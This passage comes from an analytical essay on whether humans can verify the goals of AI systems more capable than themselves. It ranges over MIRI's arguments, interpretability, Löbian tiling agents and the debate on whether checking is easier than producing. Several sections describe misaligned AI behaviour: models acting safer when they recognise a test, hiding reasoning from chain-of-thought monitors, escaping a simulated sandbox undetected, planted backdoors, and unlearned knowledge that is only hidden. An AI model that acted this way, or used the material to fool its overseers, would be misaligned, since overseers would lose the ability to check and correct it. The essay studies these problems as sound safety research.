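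Even when the managers have the system's exact output, they may not know what will follow from it. If the system drafts an email to a supplier, the managers can read it before it goes out, but they can't learn the supplier's reply from the weights. In a long task, that reply becomes part of the next input, so running a copy in advance shows them only the system's next step. Similarly, a second Deep Blue would show the machine's next move in a chess game but not Kasparov's response.

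MIRI claims that people cannot judge an output's consequences by inspecting it, because outputs take effect in a world people only partly understand. The claim is too strong as a general rule, since an engineer can check a short routine that only sorts a list. The claim is much more plausible for a plan to reorganise a whole company.

### Systems that recognise a test

A system might also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. In number 31 of his list of dangers in MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky warns that people can't rely on a system's behaviour to learn what it may want to hide. One thing it might hide, he adds, is that it understands its situation at all.

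The testers would record such a system's outputs accurately, but they would be sampling its behaviour in tests when they wanted to know about its behaviour in use. Suppose it misbehaves in one out of every thousand cases that it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and fails to recognise 3 tests in a thousand. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.001 × 0.003, or 3 in a million, which gives it about a 5% chance of passing a million tests without a failure. If it takes all real uses to be real, it will fail about a million times in a billion uses, whereas the earlier calculation allowed for only 3,000. A system that was better at recognising tests would be more likely to pass.

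There is some evidence that a model's knowledge of testing affects its results. Großmann, Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) gave models additional training on texts that describe evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that recognising a test can make a model look safer than it is. The models could also have become more cautious everywhere, so their behaviour in tests needs to be compared with their behaviour outside them. The effect might be larger or smaller in models that picked up this knowledge by themselves rather than through deliberate training. Großmann and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Kale and colleagues, in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew that someone was observing them.

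Testers who have the weights can reduce this problem by giving a copy of the model real bug reports from past customers, unchanged. A network that receives exactly the same input and random numbers will produce exactly the same output, so the copy can't treat a test differently unless the test looks different. This is harder for long tasks, where the copy's actions may differ from what happened the first time. The testers then have to make up replies from customers, websites and other programs, and those replies may not look real.

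They can also look for signs that the system has recognised a test. A model's written reasoning sometimes shows this, but may stop showing it if developers train the model against a monitor that reads the reasoning. Großmann cites Baker et al. (2025) and Korbak et al. (2025) for the finding that such training can encourage concealment. Engineers who have the weights can also examine the model's activations, as researchers did in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

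## Whether unpredictable actions imply uncheckable goals

Even with a copy of their system, the managers can predict its actions in only a small share of the situations it will meet. If verifying an agent's goals requires predicting the agent, as premise (2) of the opening argument states, then the managers can't verify the system's goal either.

### Why the premise is plausible

The best support for the premise comes from two items on Yudkowsky's list in the MIRI essay. He argues in item 28 that a powerful AI searches among options people don't consider, so "we cannot mentally check all the possibilities it examines", and in item 29 that people cannot tell by inspecting an AI's output whether its consequences will be good. Neither item mentions goals, but together they imply that an AI's goals are hard to infer.

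People usually infer goals from choices. A shopper who picks the cheaper of two identical kettles probably wants to save money, but an onlooker can conclude this only if they know about the other kettle and its price. Suppose the managers' system, while fixing a bug, replaces one encryption library with another. The system may have chosen the new library for its speed, or for a flaw that it can exploit later. An engineer who doesn't know about the flaw will see a sensible change either way, and could watch thousands of such choices without learning much about the system's goals.

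The engineer could examine the system itself instead, but Yudkowsky is pessimistic about that too. In number 17 he writes that nobody has a general way to verify a network's inner properties, as opposed to its observable behaviour. In number 25 he says that the tools researchers do have, such as graphs of which parts of a text a network is drawing on, don't help answer the question "So was it planning how to kill us or not?"

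If all four items are right, the managers can't learn the system's goal from its choices or its weights. But items 17 and 25 have nothing to do with prediction, since a small network that never surprises anyone can be just as hard to interpret as a large one. These two items are reasons to doubt that people can verify goals, but they don't support premise (2).

### Twice a hash

People can verify something about all of a program's outputs without being able to predict any of them. For example, the hash function SHA-256 turns a text into a number that looks random. Every output is a whole number between 0 and 2^256 − 1, but changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different number, and nobody knows how to find the result without doing the computation.

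Suppose a program computes the hash of its input, doubles the hash, and prints the result. Nobody can foresee what it will print for a new input, but every number it prints is even, because twice a whole number is even. This proof covers every input and would be the same for any other hash function, because it uses only the program's doubling step.

The hash program isn't an agent, and its outputs are as hard for a genius to predict as for anyone else, but a chess program provides a similar example. Suppose that on each turn a program lists the legal moves, scores them, and plays the highest-scoring one. Anna, the club player, can't predict its moves, but she can prove that it will never play an illegal one by checking the part of the program that makes the list. Her proof would still hold if someone replaced the scoring with a much stronger method.

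Other properties of unpredictable programs are much harder to check. For example, does the hash program print 0 for any input that is exactly 256 bits long? There are 2^256 such inputs and equally many possible hashes. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, the probability that none of these inputs produces 0 is

(1 − 1/2^256)^(2^256) ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

One of the program's outputs is probably 0, with a chance of about 63%, but no known method could settle this in any realistic amount of time. The outputs are just as unpredictable when the question is whether they are even, but one readable step in the program answers that question, and no such step shows whether one of them is 0. The managers would therefore like to know whether their system's goal depends on something they can read.

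### Two meanings of "predict"

Premise (2) seems more plausible than it is because "predict" has a loose sense as well as a strict one. If the managers verified that their system only wanted to write working software, they could predict that it would not steal customers' passwords for some purpose of its own. In this loose sense, knowing a system's goal does involve being able to predict something about its behavior.

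However, the copying argument supports premise (1) only for exact actions. Yudkowsky rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own, and someone who confidently forecasts that Deep Blue will win is predicting something about a stronger player. So if "predict" covers general forecasts like this one, premise (1) is false. If it means foreseeing exact actions, premise (2) is false, because Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal without foreseeing its moves. Neither meaning makes both premises true, so the conclusion does not follow.

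### How Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal

Yudkowsky explains in *Vingean reflection* that Deep Blue's programmers reasoned about how it searched through possible moves and replies, and from this reached a justified but abstract belief that it was trying to win.

They could do so because they had written the criterion Deep Blue used to choose its moves. If someone had put a minus sign in front of the score, Deep Blue would have tried to lose. Anna couldn't have predicted this version's exact moves either, but a programmer could have found the change by reading one line of code.

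The managers have no such line to read, and Vingean uncertainty can't replace it. Ben's confidence that he would lose to Deep Blue depended on believing that it was trying to win, so he couldn't use that confidence to discover its goal.

Perhaps the managers could work backwards from the system's record. Call the goal of writing working software A, and the goal of getting onto the company's servers B. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change probabilities,

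odds of A over B after the trial = odds before × P(record | A) / P(record | B)

Suppose the managers start at 9 to 1 in favour of goal A, and the system then writes ten thousand good programs. If a system with goal B would certainly have done the same, the odds stay at 9 to 1. If a system with goal B would write a bad program one time in ten thousand, on average, it would have about a 37% chance of writing ten thousand good ones, and the odds rise to about 24 to 1. The record can therefore be evidence about the goal, but its strength depends on how often a system with goal B would write a bad program, which the managers also don't know.

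A record of success is better evidence of ability than of purpose. Yudkowsky gives the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables. People who found it could guess that the cables moved electricity efficiently and that its builders were very capable, without knowing what the electricity was for.

### Looking for a goal inside a network

If a trained network has anything like Deep Blue's criterion, researchers have to find it in the weights. It may not be in any one place, and the network may not have a single stable goal.

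Researchers had hoped to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Anthropic's team had found a complete explanation difficult to achieve. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was also moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

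Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. Lindsey describes this as tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their translation method on a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. AI agents investigated the model more successfully with the method than without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

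These results count against Yudkowsky's claim, number 33 on his list, that a network's thoughts are probably too alien to translate into anything people would understand. At least some of them can be translated, although researchers still need other evidence that a description is accurate.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, is more optimistic about understanding the parts of a network directly. He studied neurons, the small units whose activations a network combines at each step. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, partly because one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks they misread the evidence, and that the things a neuron detects are usually related. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy",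 and eventually the phrase "do it yourself".

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

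Others are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. The two estimates may conflict less than they seem to, since someone can know what most neurons respond to and still understand very little of what the network computes with them.

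The second kind of understanding matters more to the managers. Suppose they find a neuron in their system that responds to passwords. The system might use it to keep passwords out of its logs or to collect them. Similarly, a reader could know that a routine in Deep Blue counted pawns without knowing whether extra pawns raised or lowered the score.

Researchers have had some success at finding particular behaviours. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of models before and after additional training that gave them hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor, and the comparison helped an auditor find those behaviours. This is closer to what the managers need, but the researchers had planted the behaviours themselves and had each model's earlier version. The managers don't know whether their system has a hidden aim, and may have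 no earlier version that they trust.

Shone and Dunlap also tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A tester who saw only the model's answers might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

If the managers found a harmful aim, they would probably want to train it away. Yudkowsky warns in number 27 that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts favours partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that the detector misses. After such training, finding no harmful aim with the same detector would be weaker evidence that the system has none.

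Yudkowsky's claim in number 25 that people have "no idea" what is going on inside networks is no longer true. Number 17 has held up better, because researchers can find a planted backdoor or translate one activation but still have no general way to verify what a system is trying to do.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

Many models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before answering. A model that is planning something harmful may write the plan there, and text is far easier to read than the model's activations. Companies therefore often use one AI system to monitor another's chain of thought and actions.

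This source of evidence is getting weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best previously tested model had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

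Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when testers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has not published figures on how often models do this without being told to. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded undetected, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the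 most complicated actions.

Monitoring models through their written reasoning will probably keep getting harder. OpenAI researchers found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without writing. Later stages of training can give models more control over what their reasoning shows. The researchers call these abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

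None of this makes the models harder to predict by running a copy. But if a model doesn't write out its reasoning, readers have less evidence of how it reached its answer.

Monitoring is also a different task from verifying a goal. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor can stop a system from copying passwords without anyone knowing why it tried. A system that never triggers the monitor may still have a harmful goal that it hasn't yet acted on.

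### A better argument for pessimism

Without premise (2), there is still a good argument that the managers can't verify their system's goal today:

1. To verify that a system has a certain goal, people need a precise statement of what having that goal amounts to, and a reliable way to find out whether the statement is true of the system.
2. For trained networks and the goals that people care about most, they have neither.
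3. So people cannot currently verify that trained networks have those goals.

Deep Blue's programmers could write down what winning meant because the rules of chess define checkmate. There is no agreed definition of what must be true of a neural network's weights for its goal to be writing working software. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of goals, but without one that fits this case, even people who understood the network's arithmetic perfectly might disagree about its goal.

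The new argument doesn't depend on who is more capable. It also applies to a small network that writes worse code than any of the company's engineers. Greater capability can still make verification harder in practice, because a more capable system may be better at hiding its aims and may do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Greater capability can also help with verification. Shone and Dunlap used an AI agent to choose which neurons to study, and better agents could examine far more of a network than people have time for.

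The conclusion also applies only to the present, which fits Yudkowsky's own view better than the original argument does. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Such a textbook could explain how to read networks well enough and define what to look for, if those are the obstacles to verifying a goal, but it couldn't help with verification if that required predicting every action of a stronger agent.

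## How an agent could approve a more capable successor

Even with a precise statement of their system's goal and a design they could read, the managers might be unable to check the system because it is more capable than they are. Since at least 2012, researchers at MIRI have studied a version of this problem in which an AI system with a known goal takes the managers' place and must decide whether to install a more capable successor.

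MIRI chose this case because it expected people to build AI systems that would improve themselves. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that the final system would then depend on how well the first one had reasoned about its successors. They thought existing methods could verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but that an AI general running a whole war would be a different problem because it would come up with strategies nobody expected.

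By Vinge's Principle, an agent can't approve a more capable successor by working out everything the successor will do. This rules out backward induction, a standard planning method that starts from the last decision and works back to the present, finding the best choice in every possible situation. In MIRI's 2015 report *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares therefore called for models of more abstract reasoning.

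Vingean reflection is reasoning about whether to build or trust a more capable agent without knowing its exact future actions. Yudkowsky points out that this kind of reasoning may be very common. For example, a chess player who decides to think for another minute expects those thoughts to help, but doesn't yet know what they will be.

In the formal work, this becomes a rule that the first agent may mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, phrases such as "for every action" and "there is an action". The first agent can rely on "whatever the successor does, it will first have proved that the action serves the goal", but not on "the successor will open gate three at noon".

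### Agents that act on proofs

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff built a mathematical model on this idea in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A tiling agent approves successors very similar to itself, with similar goals, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a version short enough to go through here.

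Suppose an agent operates a dam and its goal is to keep the town below dry. For every situation it has a default action, such as releasing water slowly. It also has a suggester, a clever program that proposes other actions and must supply a proof that each one serves the goal at least as well as the default. If a simple checker finds the proof valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the default. Nobody has to trust the suggester, because even a malicious one could get an action past the checker only by proving that the action met this standard.

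The proofs use a formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. One example is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics.

Now suppose the agent can replace itself with a new one that has a faster computer and a much better suggester but still uses T. Assume that the new agent's default actions are no worse than the old agent's. The old agent would like to reason as follows:

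1. Whatever the new agent does, it will either take the default action or have a proof in T that its action is at least as good.
2. If T proves that an action is at least as good as the default, then it is.
3. So whatever the new agent does will be at least as good as the default.

The old agent can establish (1) by reading the new checker's code. It doesn't have to understand the new suggester or predict any of its proposals.

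The trouble is with (2). Most mathematicians would accept it for ZFC because they believe ZFC's theorems are true. But the old agent acts only on what it can prove in T, so it would need a proof in T that T's own proofs are reliable.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published the relevant theorem in 1955. Write □φ for "T proves φ", where φ is any statement. For any theory T that includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs,

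if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

In words, T can prove that its own proof of φ would be reliable only if T can already prove φ.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Adding "φ is false" to T as an axiom gives a new theory, which proves that T doesn't prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. But if T doesn't prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T can't cause a contradiction. So the new theory proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

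For the dam, let φ be "opening gate three is at least as good as the default". The old agent can trust a future proof of φ only if T already proves φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes the general point that a proof system can trust itself only on statements it already proves. The old agent needs this trust for every action the new agent might take, so T would have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, including opening all the gates in a storm.

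So the old agent can't approve the new one this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. It applies to an exact copy of the old agent too, since the copy also uses T.

### Logical strength and other kinds of strength

The old agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Suppose the new agent uses a theory T′, and T proves that everything T′ proves about these actions is true. Then (2) holds for T′, and the rest of the argument holds.

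The argument doesn't depend on the new agent's speed or on how it searches for proofs. The old agent could approve a new agent that runs a billion times faster and finds plans the old one would never have found. But it couldn't approve a slow copy of itself with a useless suggester if that copy used T. In this model, the barrier comes from the new agent's logical strength, meaning which statements its theory can prove.

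This is a counterexample to the claim that a weaker agent can never verify what a stronger one will aim at, at least if "weaker" means having less compute or being worse at search. But the model doesn't cover a successor that relies on facts the old agent has never heard of, because the old agent has to prove that the new one's measure of good results fits its own.

This approach allows only a limited number of rewrites, because each successor must use a weaker theory than the agent that approves it. Let T0 be ZFC, let T1 be ZFC plus axioms that whatever ZFC proves is true, let T2 add the same axioms about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites, the agent is using T0 and can't approve another successor.

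An agent could start with T1000000 instead. If it rewrote itself once a day, it would have enough theories for more than 2,700 years. But Fallenstein and Soares count carrying on unchanged as a choice of successor, so every decision uses up a theory. At a thousand decisions a second, a million theories would last less than 17 minutes.

Gödel machines have the same problem. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed them as programs that rewrite themselves whenever they can prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares found a second problem. A Gödel machine can't prove that its theory is consistent, and in an inconsistent theory every statement has a proof. The machine therefore can't rule out that carrying on would lead it to approve the best possible plan by luck, so it can't prove that any particular rewrite is better.

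### The agent that never presses the button

Giving the agent (2) as an axiom would not work. By Löb's theorem, any theory with an axiom that all its own proofs are reliable is inconsistent, so the agent could prove that any action was good enough.

Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox is a more intuitive example of how too much self-trust can go wrong. Suppose an agent wants to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that waiting again still leads to a press. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

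An agent that uses plain ZFC does press the button, because it can't prove that its later self will. So the Löbian obstacle prevents the paradox for this agent, and a repair that removes the obstacle can bring the paradox back.

The paradox also suggests that the difficulty extends beyond formal proofs, since the agent's reasoning about the button requires only that it trust its later self. Some evidence for this comes from a system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed in 2013. It used probabilities instead of proofs, partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein showed that the paradox affected it in almost the same form. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) reports a related problem for several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent when agents can refer to their own beliefs. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this.

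### Repairs and what they cost

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, in which each theory can prove that the next is reliable about certain claims. An agent can therefore keep approving successors forever. The claims must have the form "for every time t, a condition holds up to t", where a computer can check the condition for each t. "The town never floods" can take this form, unlike "someone will eventually press the button". Goals that add up rewards over time can also qualify if later rewards count for less and the total is finite.

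The agent still has to move to a new theory at every step. According to the workshop notes *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, agents of this general type can't trust an exact copy of themselves. If such an agent has a strict safety rule, it will want to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code, because it can't prove it will be safe unchanged.

Another repair, model polymorphism, relies on a parent and its successor acting at different times. It avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, and it lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself about later decisions. But the agent can't trust the copy about the decision the agent faces now. If it sees a copy finish a long calculation and choose an action, it has to repeat the calculation before it can choose the same action.

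This may not be a fault. A commenter on the notes imagined a reliable predictor telling the agent that it is about to take some action. An agent that trusted its own choices would conclude that the action must be safe and take it, even if the predictor had picked the action arbitrarily and nobody had checked that it was safe.

An agent has trouble relying even on its own notes. If it proves a difficult theorem, writes the result in a notebook, and reads it a week later, it can conclude that it once had a proof, but not that the theorem is true. Nik Weaver suggested letting the agent act on "I have proved φ" exactly as it would act on φ, without requiring it to believe φ. This lets the agent use its notes, but doesn't let it approve a successor.

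*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes an easier approach, in which the second agent may think but not act. The first agent then only has to accept the second agent's judgement about particular actions. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean that it may not change some parts of its code. The drawback is that the more capable agent never takes over.

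### Trust without proof

All of these repairs require the agent to prove that its successor is good enough. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent that accepted high probability instead of proof might avoid the obstacle.

To do this, the agent needs sensible probabilities for mathematical statements it hasn't worked out. For example, a probability of about 10% seems reasonable for the 10^100th decimal digit of pi being a 7, but ordinary probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because the digit follows from the definition of pi. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning such probabilities and improving them over time.

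The usual test of an agent's probabilities is whether a bookmaker could offer the agent bets that look fair but together guarantee it a loss. The test assumes that the bookmaker is logically omniscient. Logical induction requires only that no bookmaker with limited computing power can make unlimited profits without risking unlimited losses.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor, a reasoner that meets this standard, comes to trust its future self. Given only that it will assign a claim a probability above 80% after another year of thinking, it assigns the claim a probability of at least about 80% now, even if it doesn't know what reasoning will get it there. So it can defer to a version of itself with far more computing time, which is the kind of trust that Löb's theorem rules out for the dam agent.

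The guarantee holds only in the long run, though. Early on, a logical inductor's beliefs can be almost anything. The theorem also covers only beliefs, so more work is needed to show that an agent would trust its successor's decisions.

### From beliefs to decisions

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that choose whatever they expect to give the best result on average. It sketches proofs that, under certain assumptions, such agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves, though they might be indifferent between staying the same and changing.

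The first result is for an agent that chooses its whole plan at once, including a response to everything it might ever observe, so it has no reason to modify itself later. But as with backward induction, the agent already knows all its future actions, so it has no more capable later self to trust.

The more interesting result is for an agent that makes its decisions one at a time. Suppose the dam agent could rewrite itself in the morning to guarantee that it opens gate three in the evening. The researchers assume that opening the gate because of the rewrite is worth the same as opening it by choice. Opening gate three can't be worth more than the best evening action, and the agent knows it will pick the best action when the time comes, although it doesn't know which one that is. So it gains nothing by rewriting itself.

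The proof assumes that a rewrite changes the response to only one observation and can't cause further rewrites. It also assumes that the agent values "whatever I find to be best" at least as highly as it would value the best action if it knew which one that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they admit that the assumption almost violates Vinge's Principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens it by allowing the agent to misjudge the value, as long as the errors average out to zero as the agent learns.

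Demski's current project is closer to the managers' problem. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the project models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, to work out when the human inductor should trust the AI one.

The post *what comes with cheap math* describes two months of work on this in 2026, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, which also checked proofs in the proof assistant Lean. Several times, the English version of a result turned out to go well beyond what Lean had checked. The post lists other gaps. For example, the formal model ignores self-fulfilling prophecies and covers only what people should ask an AI system to aim for, not whether a trained system would adopt that aim.

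### From the dam agent to a trained network

Unlike the managers, the dam agent starts with a formal definition of how good each action would be, which includes almost everything it knows about the world. For a real dam, the definition would have to cover rainfall, the river and the strength of the concrete. If it left out a crack in the wall, every proof could be valid and the town could still flood. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They defend the model because logic is well suited to reasoning about code, and because they expect self-improving systems to use logic when they need to be very sure of something.

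The dam agent can also read its successor's design. It knows that the new agent will act only on valid proofs because it can find the checker in the code and see that every action must pass through it. The managers' system is a trained network whose weights contain no such checker. Even if the managers knew exactly which theories of mathematics to trust, they couldn't establish that their system acts only on valid proofs, which is the first step of the dam agent's argument.

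## Whether checking is easier than producing

The dam agent only checks its suggester's proofs and doesn't have to find a good action itself. The managers also want their system to do the difficult work while they do something easier.

Many people who work on AI expect weaker agents to be able to verify stronger ones because they believe checking an answer is easier than producing one. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but very little time to check. Jan Leike, who works on AI alignment, relies on the same belief in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says people are bad at finding the bugs in a large program, but if a language model points out a possible bug, they can tell much more easily whether it is real.

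Complexity theory seems to support the belief that checking is easier than producing. Checking a solution to one of the hardest problems in NP, such as the hosts' seating plan, is quick, but most theorists think no method can always find a solution quickly. This is the conjecture that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of questions that a polynomial-time method can answer.

### A program that halts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected in 2022 that NP is a biased sample of problems, because it contains only those whose solutions are easy to check. People who think mostly about NP will naturally conclude that checking is the easy part. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he gave an example from outside NP. It is easy to write a program that halts, or eventually stops running, such as one that only prints "hello", but no method can decide for every program whether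 it halts. As in the proof of the time hierarchy theorem, any proposed method fails on a program that applies the method to its own text and then does the opposite of what the method predicts.

A commenter suggested semiprimes, which are products of two primes, as a better example. Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633, and a computer can quickly multiply primes with thousands of digits. But no published general method lets an ordinary computer quickly check whether a number that large has exactly two prime factors when it is given only the product.

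In both examples, the producer chooses one convenient object, while the checker has to handle any object. With a sudoku, the solver and the checker have the same puzzle. Another commenter pointed out that checking can't be harder than solving in that case, because the checker could ignore the proposed answer and solve the puzzle from scratch. So Wentworth's example refutes the general claim that checking is easier than producing, but it doesn't show that managers will have trouble checking work they have asked for.

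### Sending it back

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, made this point in the comments using the example of a pile of sand. Suppose a buyer wants a pile more than six inches tall, and the supplier delivers one that measures 6.0000001 inches. The buyer would need very precise instruments and a definition of "tall" for sand to check it, but could instead ask for a taller pile.

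A buyer of programs can do the same. Suppose the supplier delivers a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and halts if it finds one. The buyer can ask for a program that more obviously halts instead of trying to settle whether arithmetic is consistent. The buyer will reject some good programs this way, but the strategy works if there are plenty of clear cases. Similarly, according to one commenter, most websites don't let users enter raw HTML, the code that web pages are written in, because it is hard to tell whether a piece of it is harmless. They accept a simpler format instead.

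Other commenters wanted the producer to supply a proof with the product. Someone who has made a semiprime knows its two prime factors, and a buyer who receives them can multiply them and quickly test that each is prime. Someone who has written a program that halts can point out that its only loop counts down from a thousand. The buyer can also reject a proof that is too hard to follow.

This only helps if the producer has a proof. The designers of AES, a widely used encryption method, had no proof that nobody could break it, and there still isn't one. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier discussion between Wentworth, Christiano and others, a commenter guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had spent learning to recognise a good encryption method. Christiano still thought that recognising a good one, though it may not be trivial, was clearly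 easier than designing one.

Christiano also replied to Wentworth that it is very hard to tell whether a program has a security problem, but usually easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. People could therefore use AI systems to look for flaws and then check the flaws those systems report. He had looked at some entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

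Wentworth answered that people wouldn't notice the counterexamples even if they were common, because a flaw that is hard to confirm is also hard to recognise as a counterexample. But as Christiano said, someone who can't explain a security flaw convincingly can still prove it exists by attacking the program. This works well for software that engineers can attack on an isolated machine, but less well for a plan to reorganise a company, where carrying out the plan may be the only way to demonstrate the flaw fully.

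### When someone else picks the cases

Wentworth also thought that sending back doubtful cases wouldn't work against an adversary, who would look for bad products that seem clearly good. The buyer in Christiano's example knows that the 6.0000001-inch pile is doubtful. But if the supplier hid a bucket under a thin layer of sand, the buyer might accept the pile without checking further.

Wentworth argues that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried the death penalty, he says, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that almost nobody would write papers either if errors in them carried the same penalty, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. Whether such a chance is enough depends on the stakes. If the managers' reviewers catch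 nine in ten attempts at sabotage, that might deter a contractor who fears a lawsuit, but it is not very reassuring if a single success would give the system control of the company's servers.

Training can have a similar effect even if nobody intends to deceive. If developers reward a system for alignment proposals that look good to reviewers, Wentworth argued, they also reward proposals that fool reviewers. A commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose 2^200 possible texts look like promising proposals, and 2^100 of them would actually work. A random choice from the promising ones then has a probability of

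2^100 / 2^200 = 2^(−100)

of working, or less than one in a million trillion trillion. Christiano objected that this kind of counting would be just as damning for proposals by human researchers. He is right that it proves too much, since neither people nor AI systems pick their proposals at random from everything that looks promising.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, make a more careful version of the argument. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where there are no clear criteria for success and experts may disagree. Human judgement is systematically wrong about some fuzzy tasks. If developers train a system on that judgement, it will learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers miss. The researchers argue that people could therefore end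 up confident in a false safety assessment even without deliberate sabotage.

### "There is a flaw" and "there is no flaw"

One commenter was puzzled by Christiano's optimism about using AI systems to find flaws. An AI system points out a problem, people fix it, and the system points out another. The commenter didn't see how this process could ever establish that no problems are left.

Much of the dispute comes down to the form of the claim someone wants to check, in particular whether it begins with "there is" or "for every". Suppose an engineer claims that the managers' system has written a program with a flaw:

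There is an input x on which the program leaks a password.

If this is true, x is a short certificate. The managers can run the program on x and watch it leak the password, regardless of who found x or why. Christiano's argument is about claims of this form. "This number is a semiprime" also has this form, since it means that there are two primes whose product is the number. Those primes are the certificate, and the only problem was that the producer withheld them. "This program halts" means that the program stops after some number of steps. A record of the run would prove it, but that record could be longer than any limit set in advance, which is how the question can be undecidable.

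Now suppose the managers want to know that the program is safe:

For every input x, the program does not leak a password.

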